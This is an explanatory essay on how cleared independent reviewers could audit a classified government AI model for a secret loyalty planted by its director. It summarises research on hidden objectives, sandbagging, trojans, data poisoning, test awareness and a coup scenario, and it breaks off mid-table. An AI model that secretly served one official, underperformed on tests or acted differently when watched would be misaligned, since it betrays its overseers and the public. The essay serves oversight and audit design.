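# Independent cleared review bodies with access to the weights of a classified national AI model

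## What a review body would check, and why secrecy makes it necessary

An independent cleared review body, or reviewer, is a group outside a secret government AI program whose staff hold the security clearances needed to examine the program's work. The program is the government organization that trains and runs a national model, which is a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) that a government builds or controls and keeps classified. The reviewer's main task is to check whether the people who control the model have trained it to serve them personally. People without clearances can't find this out because the model is classified, so a cleared reviewer has to check.

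### Models, weights and secrets

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it behaves. Software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Training software sets the weights, rather than engineers choosing them one by one. It starts from random values, compares the model's output with a target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training reward some kinds of answer over others and give the model much of its character.

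The same training procedure works for honest and dishonest purposes. A developer can reward a model for polite answers, or for answers that protect a particular official. In both cases, the effect is spread across the weights as small numerical differences, and no single line in the file describes it. A reviewer therefore needs the weights but cannot find a planted disposition just by reading them, and the methods for detecting one are still at an early stage.

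Deployment means any use of the model for real work, including use inside the program itself. An engineer who has the model write code for its own successor has deployed it, even if no other agency has seen it yet.

American officials classify information whose release would harm national security as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they expect. A clearance is the executive's finding that a person may be trusted with information up to a given level, but the holder may see only what a particular job requires. A special access program further limits access to people on a restricted list. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list learns nothing about the work and may not even know it exists. The executive grants the clearances and keeps the lists, so unless a law provides otherwise, the officials above a program decide who may examine it.

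### How near governments are to a national model

American agencies already run frontier models on secret networks, but companies built those models. In 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection AI to bring their models and infrastructure into classified military settings, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

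Until now, such models have answered questions about classified documents without learning from them, but a Pentagon plan would change this. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report citing a US defense official, a copy of a company's model would be trained on classified material in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see it only rarely. Officials want to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. One known risk is that a single model used across the whole department could give people information above their clearance, as Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warns in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

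Under the plan, training on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would embed that intelligence in the weights, so the government would have good reason to classify the weights. Outsiders can inspect the public versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models, but they could no longer study the version in use once the Pentagon had retrained a copy on secret data.

Spending on computing is moving in the same direction. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve that sum, while the administration was shifting another $800 million from other uses to buy capacity sooner. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, in data centers physically separate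 from the public internet. A shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips had kept the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT there. Amazon has since announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for the intelligence agencies (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). The cloud company CoreWeave is to run its AI service with the contractor Leidos inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

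The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort that began in November 2025 and has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, appears to be applying AI to particular scientific problems rather than building a government model. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists work on fusion, rare-earth extraction, chip design and particle accelerators. The general-purpose models come from industry. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the donors. The mission's director, Darío Gil, complained of limited funds in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By then, both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office.

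None of this reporting shows that a government has its own frontier model. American agencies use companies' models, and the Pentagon wants retrained copies of them. But the reporting covers only the United States, and it would not include a program that had stayed secret. If a retrained copy under Pentagon control were among the most capable models of its time, it would also count as a national model, whoever built the original, because government control and classification are enough to exclude outsiders.

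Ownership could change too. President Trump said "I might" when TIME asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the government's 9.9% stake in Intel, which came without a board seat. A similar stake would give officials no control over the companies' weights. Some advocate full public ownership, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but it remains a proposal.

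### What could go wrong inside such a program

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper sets out the danger, starting from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking would weaken that limit on power, and the paper describes three ways this could happen.

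In the simplest scenario, AI systems replace staff and openly obey a single leader. For example, a head of state points out that he commands the armed forces and asks for military systems that follow his orders. He gets them during a crisis, before anyone has settled what the systems should do when his orders conflict with the law.

A secret loyalty is a disposition deliberately put into a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the loyalty's principal. It is hard to see because the model appears to serve the institution that uses it and works for the principal when it can. Exclusive access, which doesn't require a disloyal model, means that a few officials keep the strongest capabilities to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or break into other systems while everyone else has weaker tools.

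Each of these dangers can make the others worse. AI researchers that openly obey a director can build a secret loyalty to him into the next model, with no human colleague to object. That model can build the same loyalty into its successor. It can also deliberately underperform on tests when the director wishes, so that outsiders underestimate its capabilities. Forethought illustrates this with "Project Prometheus", a fictional centralized American AI program set in 2030. Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems, has them build loyalty to himself into every later model, and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots.

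In April 2025, the paper judged that it would be very difficult at the time to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work took many technical steps and the known examples of deceptive training were crude and easy to discover. Its concern depends on models becoming better at hiding a loyalty and on automated research leaving few humans watching. A reader who doubts that either will happen soon has reason to doubt the urgency. However, classification partly creates the second condition even without automation, since it reduces the number of people who see the work and forbids them to discuss it.

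Forethought recommends auditing models for hidden objectives, with comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. A secret loyalty may require unusual techniques, and an auditor who can see how developers made the model has a better chance of noticing them. Forethought also recommends that developers take a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. This check would not detect a loyalty introduced during training.

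The paper recommends that governments build technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature. It advises against centralizing AI development in a single project unless other risks require one, though it grants that a single project might better protect its weights from foreign theft and face less pressure to race. If a state does centralize development, the paper recommends oversight by several bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and sharing information about the project with representatives of all major parties.

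The paper's discussion of a single project also raises the most serious difficulty for any reviewer. A program far ahead of everyone else would know more than its auditors about both planting and detecting loyalties. Its internal audits would also be unreliable, since the AI systems conducting them might share the loyalty they were looking for. The paper proposes giving auditors the same AI research tools as the developers. This is awkward in a classified program because the best available tool may be the national model itself, in which case reviewers would be relying on the model they are investigating.

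Testing can also come too late. Even if a military buyer tests a model very carefully, the program's internal systems may already have had a secret loyalty and tried to help their successors pass the tests. A reviewer who arrives only when the model is ready for other agencies has missed the earlier deployment inside the program.

### Why the usual checks do not reach a classified program

Commercial models receive a good deal of scrutiny that nobody designed as oversight. Millions of customers ask them odd questions and compare the answers. Academics buy access and test for bias, or download the weights where a company has published them. A classified national model receives none of this scrutiny because its users are agency employees, who see only the answers that bear on their own work and may not publish them or discuss them with a friend in another office.

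Reporters do sometimes learn of government secrets, as when current and former officials told them about the $9 billion chip request. A sum of money is easy for a source to describe, but a reporter who heard that a model favored its director could not test the claim, and the source would risk prosecution for making it.

Courts require a plaintiff who can show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. A person harmed by a slanted intelligence summary would have even more trouble showing an injury, because they would probably never have heard of the summary. Even if a case goes forward, the executive can invoke the state secrets privilege to ask the judge to exclude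 evidence on national security grounds.

Suppliers are currently a partial check on how the government uses AI. The New York Times report describes a contract then being negotiated between Anthropic and the government, with terms to keep the NSA from using the company's model on Americans' data. A company can negotiate such terms because it owns the model, but it cannot easily see whether the government follows them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data. If the government built the model itself, no supplier would be there to negotiate terms.

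The remaining check is the people inside the program. The same post notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and warns that replacing officers and officials with AI would remove this check. An employee who discovered a secret loyalty in the model might well want to report it, but would need to find someone with the right clearance, a place on the access list, enough technical knowledge to understand the report, and no duty to pass it to the director. A reviewer could meet all of these requirements.

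### Four candidate reviewers and three questions

American institutions offer four bodies that could take on the work:

- Congressional committees with technical staff would add machine-learning experts to the committees that already oversee secret programs and vote on their money.
- An independent technical board would be a new body, created by law, with expert members and no other job than to examine the national model.
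- Red teams from other agencies would attack the model as an adversary would, with staff drawn from places such as the NSA, which has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of companies' models, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
- National laboratories, the Energy Department's research centers, would bring scientists who already hold clearances and supercomputers large enough to run the model.

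The most limited form of access to the model is black-box access, which lets reviewers send it inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them read the weights and the model's internal activity as it runs. The audits that Forethought recommends would require access to the training data and code as well.

A reviewer who finds a secret loyalty also needs the power to block, which is the legal authority to stop or delay a deployment rather than only advise against it. Without this power, the reviewer depends on the program's superiors to act on the advice, and they may be in a hurry or may be the people the model is secretly loyal to.

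Finally, the reviewer needs protection from the executive. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and dismissing the reviewer would be among the simplest ways to do so. Removal protection, a legal limit on the President's ability to dismiss an official, matters most if the principal turns out to be the President or someone he wants to keep.

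### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. No real program, model or official stands behind it.

A classified American special access program has finished training a national model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up about two terabytes and would fit on one portable drive. A person reading one weight per second would need more than 31,000 years to finish. The program's director reports to officials whom the President can dismiss. In 30 days the model is due to enter service across the intelligence agencies, where it will summarize reports, rank threats and draft the assessments that reach the President.

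The program's director has had the model trained to be loyal to him. The model follows its written specification in nearly all its work, and it has passed every test the program's own staff have run. But when a task affects the director's position, such as an allegation against him or a proposal to give part of his budget to another office, the model slants its answer in his favor. It also passes the loyalty on to any successor it helps train. Some of the program's engineers already use the model to write training code, so deployment has begun by the definition above.

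The director says that outside access to the weights would endanger the country's most valuable secret. The claim suits him, but it is partly true, since a foreign service that copied the two terabytes of weights would have the model. A reviewer who asks for access on the first day has 30 days to answer that objection, find a disposition that the program's own tests missed, and get the deployment stopped, without being dismissed by someone who would prefer not to know.

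## What a reviewer can find with the weights and without them

In the invented case, a reviewer has 30 days to find a model's hidden loyalty to the director of the program. The tests the reviewer can try depend on whether the program provides a screen for typing questions, permission to retrain a copy of the model, the weights, or the training data and earlier versions of the model. Researchers have measured how well the main tests work by planting a behavior in a model and asking other people, or other AI systems, to find it. The tests work less well than a reviewer would hope, and the most access doesn't always produce the best results.

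### Questions and answers

Reviewers with black-box access have to look for a pattern in the model's answers. For the director's model, they could submit the same misconduct allegation twice, once against the director and once against the head of another office, and compare the two summaries. This takes little effort and requires no theory of how the model works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists as an advantage that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true for the questions a reviewer has tried, as long as the tested model is the one that will enter service.

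*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explained why auditors need more than queries, at a time when outside audits of the leading companies' models consisted of little else. Queries can prove that a language model has a fault but not that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input. Auditors test the inputs they guess will matter, and may miss a planted fault that only other inputs would reveal. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Filters around the model may block bad answers before the tester sees them. Asking the model to explain its decisions helps little, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached the answer.

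Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried black-box methods on models with a secret loyalty to one politician. The loyalty showed itself only with users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them for that politician's benefit. The experiment used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue;
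- doing the same with what looks like the model's private notes;
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a raw piece of text;
- letting the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

For each technique, the researchers ran ten handwritten prompts three times on each model. An automated judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked every flag by hand. They repeated this for five levels of knowledge an auditor might start with.

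| Level | What the auditor knows | Verified detections per technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 0–33% |

Knowing when the loyalty activated helped the auditor only if they also knew whom the model served. This is mildly good news for a reviewer inside government, who can list the likely principals: the director, the director's superiors, the President and a few dozen others. But even with the right name, the best technique succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long, adaptive conversations with a model. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones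 until it was given both the principal and the activation condition.

The samples are small. Thirty answers without a detection are compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11%, and they came from only ten prompts. These particular prompts failed, but a more inventive tester might do better. The largest test model had 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the invented national model, and its loyalty concerned political violence rather than office politics.

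Another test supports the paired allegations described above. With full knowledge of the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger replaced the principal's name with those of four other politicians. The fixed techniques detected the loyalty in 18% of answers for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. A reviewer who already suspects the right person and knows roughly what triggers the loyalty can therefore confirm the suspicion by swapping names.

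### Retraining a copy

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. A developer can allow it without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online interface. Reviewers use fine-tuning to bring out abilities the model has but doesn't show. A model that deliberately scores badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, may reveal its real ability after a little training on correct answers.

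In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest to test whether this works. The researchers came from Anthropic, the research organization FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, of which two were sandbagging. The other three performed honestly but had odd habits that might attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, prompting the models and examining their internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models.

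The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, and got two of the five right, which is still worse than chance. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example was enough to bring both sandbagging models up to full performance. But fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a sudden improvement was only weak evidence of sandbagging.

Four full-time reviewers in the invented case would have roughly 700 working hours in 30 days, about three times what this team had, to examine a model about 14 times larger. Fine-tuning would be better suited to measuring the model's ability than its loyalty. The tests in the contest had clear right answers that a reviewer can train the model on, but a fair summary of a complaint against the director has no single right answer. Training on one kind of test question also failed to undo sandbagging on other kinds.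 Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging even when they can't detect it. That is sensible for an honest developer, but if a reviewer removes the sandbagging without learning that someone tampered with the model, that person still runs the program and can do it again.

### Weights and internal activity

With white-box access, reviewers can record and change the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. They can train a probe, a small program that learns to tell apart the internal activity behind, for example, honest and deceptive answers. A sparse autoencoder can break this activity into features that a person can name, such as "criticism of government". Reviewers can also add a pattern to the activity to push the model toward honesty and see whether its answers change. They can calculate how each small change to an input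 would alter the output, which lets a computer search for inputs that cause bad behavior.

Casper and colleagues argued that such methods could supply evidence that a fault is absent, which queries alone can't. Their example is a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no probe could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. The same reasoning is harder to apply to the director, because a model that serves the intelligence agencies has to register who the director is, and almost certainly will. If a probe detects this, the reviewer must still work out whether the model uses the information to favor him.

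Human auditors with good access have found a model's hidden objective, which is encouraging, though the result comes from a single model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. The teams didn't know what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, the kinds of access in that work varied, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, and asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

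Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any of the ten was right.

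With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which either began the target model's reply for it, had it continue raw text, or had it write the user's messages. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Pushing models toward honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

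One of the 14 behaviors resembles a personal loyalty. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. On the models with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations when it had the model write the user's messages. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which helped the agent identify the behavior. A reviewer could try the same on the national model and check whether the users it invents keep mentioning the director.

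These results weaken the claim that the weights make an audit better, at least with present tools and an automated auditor. They don't refute the argument of Casper and colleagues, which was about what different kinds of access make possible. Much of the failure came from how the agent worked. White-box tools produce long, noisy output, and the agent often couldn't turn a good clue into the right guess. It also neglected useful black-box tools. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. People with more time and experience may get more from the same evidence, as the 2025 contest suggests.

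The best black-box tools also need more access than an ordinary user has. Someone using an agency's chat window usually can't write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. If a law promised reviewers "query access" and the program gave them a standard user account, they would lose the tests that worked best.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced a program called TrojAI in 2019 to detect trojans, planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the program's final results. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had other models for comparison, but in large models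 the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Other teams worked backward from the model to reconstruct the trigger, which took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

Neither method solved the problem for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed word. In one experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model, the researchers could see that its reply depended heavily on the trigger word, but they already knew the word. The program also found that models pick up similar weaknesses by accident, such as associating cows with grass because the training pictures showed them together. Finding an odd trigger in the weights therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone put it there.

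### Training data and earlier versions

IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organizations buy a model and never see how the developer made it. A reviewer with a legal right to inspect a government program need not be limited to the finished model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a model was made, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A reviewer may find it easier to recognize the examples that taught a model its loyalty than to recognize their effect on a trillion weights.

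Lamerton and Roger found some support for this. They took 100 random conversations from each of several models' training data and had an AI monitor rate how concerning each conversation was, from one to five. When planted conversations made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. These counts are tiny, but the monitor was given no hint about the principal, and auditors who were also given none had found nothing by questioning the models.

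With 12.5% of the conversations planted, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 of them, and the monitor probably gave more than half of those less than its top rating. The planted conversations encouraged violence, which is easy to recognize as a problem. Examples that teach a model to play down complaints about one official would be harder to spot because they would look like ordinary office writing.

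Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, show how the size of the training data makes planted text hard to catch. They consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read, and cite earlier research suggesting that about 287,000 planted tokens can be enough to corrupt a model. Even if a filter removed 99.9% of planted text, an attacker could get enough through by inserting 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. If the filter mistakenly flagged 1% of harmless text, the reviewer would have a trillion tokens to look through. They also cite research in which defenders missed planted data even though they knew exactly what it was meant to do.

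Their arithmetic concerns an outsider trying to get past an honest developer. In the invented case, the director controls the data and could give the reviewer a cleaned copy. To connect the data to the finished weights, the reviewer would need records made during training that the program can't edit. Repeating the training wouldn't confirm the connection, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights. Versions of the weights saved during training would help, though a thousand of them at two terabytes each would take up two petabytes.

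Reviewers also need earlier versions to compare with the finished model, as Lamerton and Roger show. They ran Petri, with full knowledge of the principal and condition, on three unaltered models. The smallest gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of 20 conversations, compared with 40% for its loyal version. Petri played an angry supporter of the politician and pressed for help with extreme acts, and a model with weak safeguards may go along with that whoever the politician is. A reviewer who tested only the finished model could mistake this for loyalty. The fixed techniques did not have this problem once the researchers had checked the flagged answers by hand, but about a third of the automated judge's flags were false.

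The national model might similarly soften complaints about any senior official, because much of the writing it learned from does so. If an earlier version treated complaints about the director like complaints about anyone else, and the finished version softens them, later training caused the change. Reviewers can also learn more from the weights when they can compare versions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompts.

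An earlier version is a good standard only if it isn't already loyal to the director. If a disloyal predecessor helped to train the national model, every saved version might share that loyalty, and comparing them would show no change. Reviewers would then have to compare how the model treats different people, and look for the oldest version made before the program let its own AI write training code.

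### Models that recognize tests

Most of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way during a review as it does in normal use. Taylor and colleagues, citing research from 2024 and 2025, say that frontier models can already show awareness of being evaluated and change their behavior in response. A loyal model that did this could serve the director in daily use and treat him like anyone else during the review.

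Lamerton and Roger's work hints at the difficulty. One condition for activating their models' loyalty was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test. The three main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in only 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations, even though Petri had been told what to look for. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to how narrowly the models had learned the behavior. The models might also have recognized Petri's conversations as tests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

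Cleared reviewers have an advantage here over academics, who have to invent their scenarios. They can take real reports and requests from the agencies' files, change a name, and submit them in the usual format at the usual hours. Reading the training data avoids the problem altogether, because it doesn't involve running the model.

### Four defenses and who controls them

Because every test has gaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defenses:

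- Infrastructure security prevents tampering with the weights, the data and the filters. It relies on access limits, approval by more than one person, and digital fingerprints of the files.
- Data auditing screens the training data and records where it came from.
- Model auditing applies black-box and white-box tests, ideally to every saved version during training as well as the final one.
- AI control assumes that the model may be compromised and limits the damage. People or software monitor what it does, restrict it to narrow tasks and keep it in isolated systems.

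Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped, and they think black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover even a simple trojan. Their advice is mainly for a developer who wants to keep a model honest and needs protection from foreign spies, terrorists, disloyal employees or a misaligned AI system. If the model is secretly loyal to the director, the threat comes from the person who controls the defences. He can approve changes to the weights, decide which data the filters admit, choose the tests and appoint the people who watch the monitoring screens.

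The defenses still have value if an independent reviewer controls them. The reviewer could keep the fingerprints and training logs, run its own tests on saved versions of the model and receive a copy of the monitoring records. AI control is especially useful here because it can continue after deployment and doesn't require anyone to have found the loyalty beforehand. A reviewer who sees the model's summaries keep favoring one official over several months has evidence that no test before deployment could have provided. By then, however, the summaries have already reached the people who rely on them.

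### The cost of a systematic search

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could list the possible principals and activating conditions, test every pairing and see which one stands out. Suppose the reviewer of the national model lists 50 officials and 200 conditions, such as a budget dispute or a complaint from a subordinate, and holds 20 test conversations for each pairing:

50 principals × 200 conditions × 20 runs = 200,000 runs

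The 200,000 conversations would take almost two years if run one after another at five minutes each. Running 24 at a time would reduce this to 29 days, just inside the deadline. Lamerton and Roger describe such a search as computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list. That may be true for a university group, but a government that can train a frontier model can probably afford that many conversations with it.

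False alarms would be a manageable problem. If the model shows its loyalty in 40% of conversations with the right principal and condition, and a wrong pairing produces a loyal-looking answer 10% of the time, the right pairing would give about 8 loyal-looking answers out of 20. Around four of the 9,999 wrong pairings would also give at least 8 by chance. The reviewer could tell the right pairing from these by running a few hundred more conversations on each, a small addition to the original 200,000.

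An incomplete list is much harder to fix. The principal could be a friend of the director who holds no office, or the condition could be a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to include. All 200,000 conversations would then show nothing wrong, and the reviewer could not tell why. Even when training data and internal activity don't settle the question, they can suggest names and conditions to add to the list.

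### Three reviewers and the same blind spot

A government might appoint several reviewers in the hope that one will catch what the others miss. Suppose three of them examine the national model and each has a 40% chance of finding the loyalty, so each has a 60% chance of missing it. If their methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

If three teams share the same blind spots, they all miss the same problems, and the chance that all three miss a given problem stays at 60%. Three teams that type similar questions into the same interface would be close to this case. The chance would be nearer 22% if one team questioned the model, another studied its internal activity and a third read the training data.

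Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence that different methods miss different things. Their agent found models that deferred too readily to users in 17 of 64 investigations when it used only the chat interface, and in 41 when it had summaries of Petri's conversations. For models that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 60 of 64 investigations with only the chat interface, but in 37 with the summaries. Someone choosing a second reviewer should therefore ask what the new team would do differently, even if its overall success rate is no better than the first team's.

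Adding reviewers also increases the risk of false accusations. If each of the three had a 10% chance of wrongly accusing an honest model, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 27%, again assuming independence. The British contest, in which one team accused all three honest models, suggests that 10% may be optimistic. If a single accusation is enough to stop a deployment, honest programs will face repeated delays and officials will have a reason to ignore the next accusation. Requiring a second team to repeat the finding, using an earlier version of the model or other officials' names for comparison, would reduce this risk.

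### How much a clean result is worth

A review that finds nothing makes a secret loyalty less likely, and a better search lowers the likelihood more. Suppose an official starts with a 10% suspicion that the national model has a secret loyalty, and that reviewers never report one that isn't there. A clean result from one reviewer with a 40% chance of finding an existing loyalty lowers the suspicion to about 6%. Clean results from three such reviewers with independent methods lower it to about 2%, but if all three would miss the same loyalties, it stays at about 6%.

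Nobody knows how often a reviewer would find hidden behavior in a frontier model whose own developer is trying to deceive the reviewer. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, even with ten guesses allowed. Each model learned its hidden behavior through short, narrow extra training, and the researchers warn that this may make it easier to audit than a model whose behavior developed more diffusely. A team of experts with weeks to spend could do better than the AI agent that produced these figures. Finding and removing a planted behavior wouldn't provide certainty either, since Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be sure a model is clean after treatment.

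A clean result therefore means little unless the reviewer explains how it searched. Casper and colleagues argue that readers of any audit need to know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For the national model, the reviewer should state whether it saw the weights and the training data, which versions it compared, and which officials and conditions it tested. It should also identify the exact file by its fingerprint, because the result applies only to those weights. If the program trains the model further, the reviewer will need to examine it again.

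## How cleared reviewers could inspect the weights

To answer the director's objection in the invented case, the reviewer needs a way to inspect two terabytes of weights without making them easier to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, covers much of the security side and draws on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. The report was written for companies worried about theft, but the same precautions would determine what an inspector can do.

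### Getting people in

A review body might send ten people, mostly machine-learning specialists but also a security officer and an engineer to run the computers. Each would need a Top Secret clearance and a place on the program's access list.

Nobody could arrange this from scratch within the director's 30-day deadline. At a July 2024 hearing, printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2026), chairman Mark Warner recalled that a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average when the backlog was at its worst, after a data breach in 2014. The backlog had since fallen from as many as 750,000 cases to about 200,000, but even a two-month wait would be too long. The reviewer's staff therefore need to be cleared and on the list before there is anything to inspect.

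The director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told the same hearing that his agency provides vetting for 95% of the federal government. If the Pentagon ran the national model, it would therefore also be vetting the people sent to inspect the model.

### Whose computers run the model

To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to load the weights into the memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. The national model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory:

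2,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25 chips

Servers usually hold eight such chips, so the reviewer would need four servers, which would also have some memory free for the conversations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have roughly 190 gigabytes of memory each, so 11 would be enough.

Some of the tests need more than one running copy of the model. Comparing the finished model with an earlier version is easiest with both loaded at once. Retraining takes far more memory than running the model, because the software stores several other numbers alongside each weight, such as the latest adjustment and an average of past ones. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight.

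| Task | Memory for the numbers alone | H100 chips | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 2 terabytes | 25 | about 11 |
| Run two versions side by side | 4 terabytes | 50 | about 22 |
| Retrain every weight | 16 terabytes | 200 | about 85 |

Less demanding methods of retraining adjust a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged. They need little more memory than running the model, and they would be enough for many tests.

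White-box tests also produce a lot of data. If the model has 120 layers and each produces 25,000 numbers for every token, a complete record of its internal activity takes six megabytes per token, or six gigabytes for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Full records of the 200,000 conversations in a systematic search would fill 1.2 petabytes. Reviewers would analyze most of the data as the model runs and save only a small part.

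An organization that has trained a frontier model could easily spare 50 chips, but a congressional committee or a small board is unlikely to own any. If the reviewer has to borrow the program's machines, the program's staff could say they are busy, which would be plausible when the CIA and the NSA are short of chips themselves. The law would have to give the reviewer its own computers or a fixed share of the program's, with priority over the program's other work. Sixty-four H100s would have enough memory to hold two versions of the model at once, with about a terabyte left over.

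### Tools in, notes out

RAND describes three ways for people to work with weights without being able to walk off with them.

| Arrangement | What users can do | What a reviewer could test | Most people RAND would admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Send in text or numbers and receive the model's final output | Answers to questions, and the effects of some retraining | No fixed number |
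| Capped output | Run any code on the weights, but take out very little data | Internal activity as well | 100 |
| Sealed room | Use the weights freely on a disconnected network that no electronic device may enter or leave | Everything | 50 |

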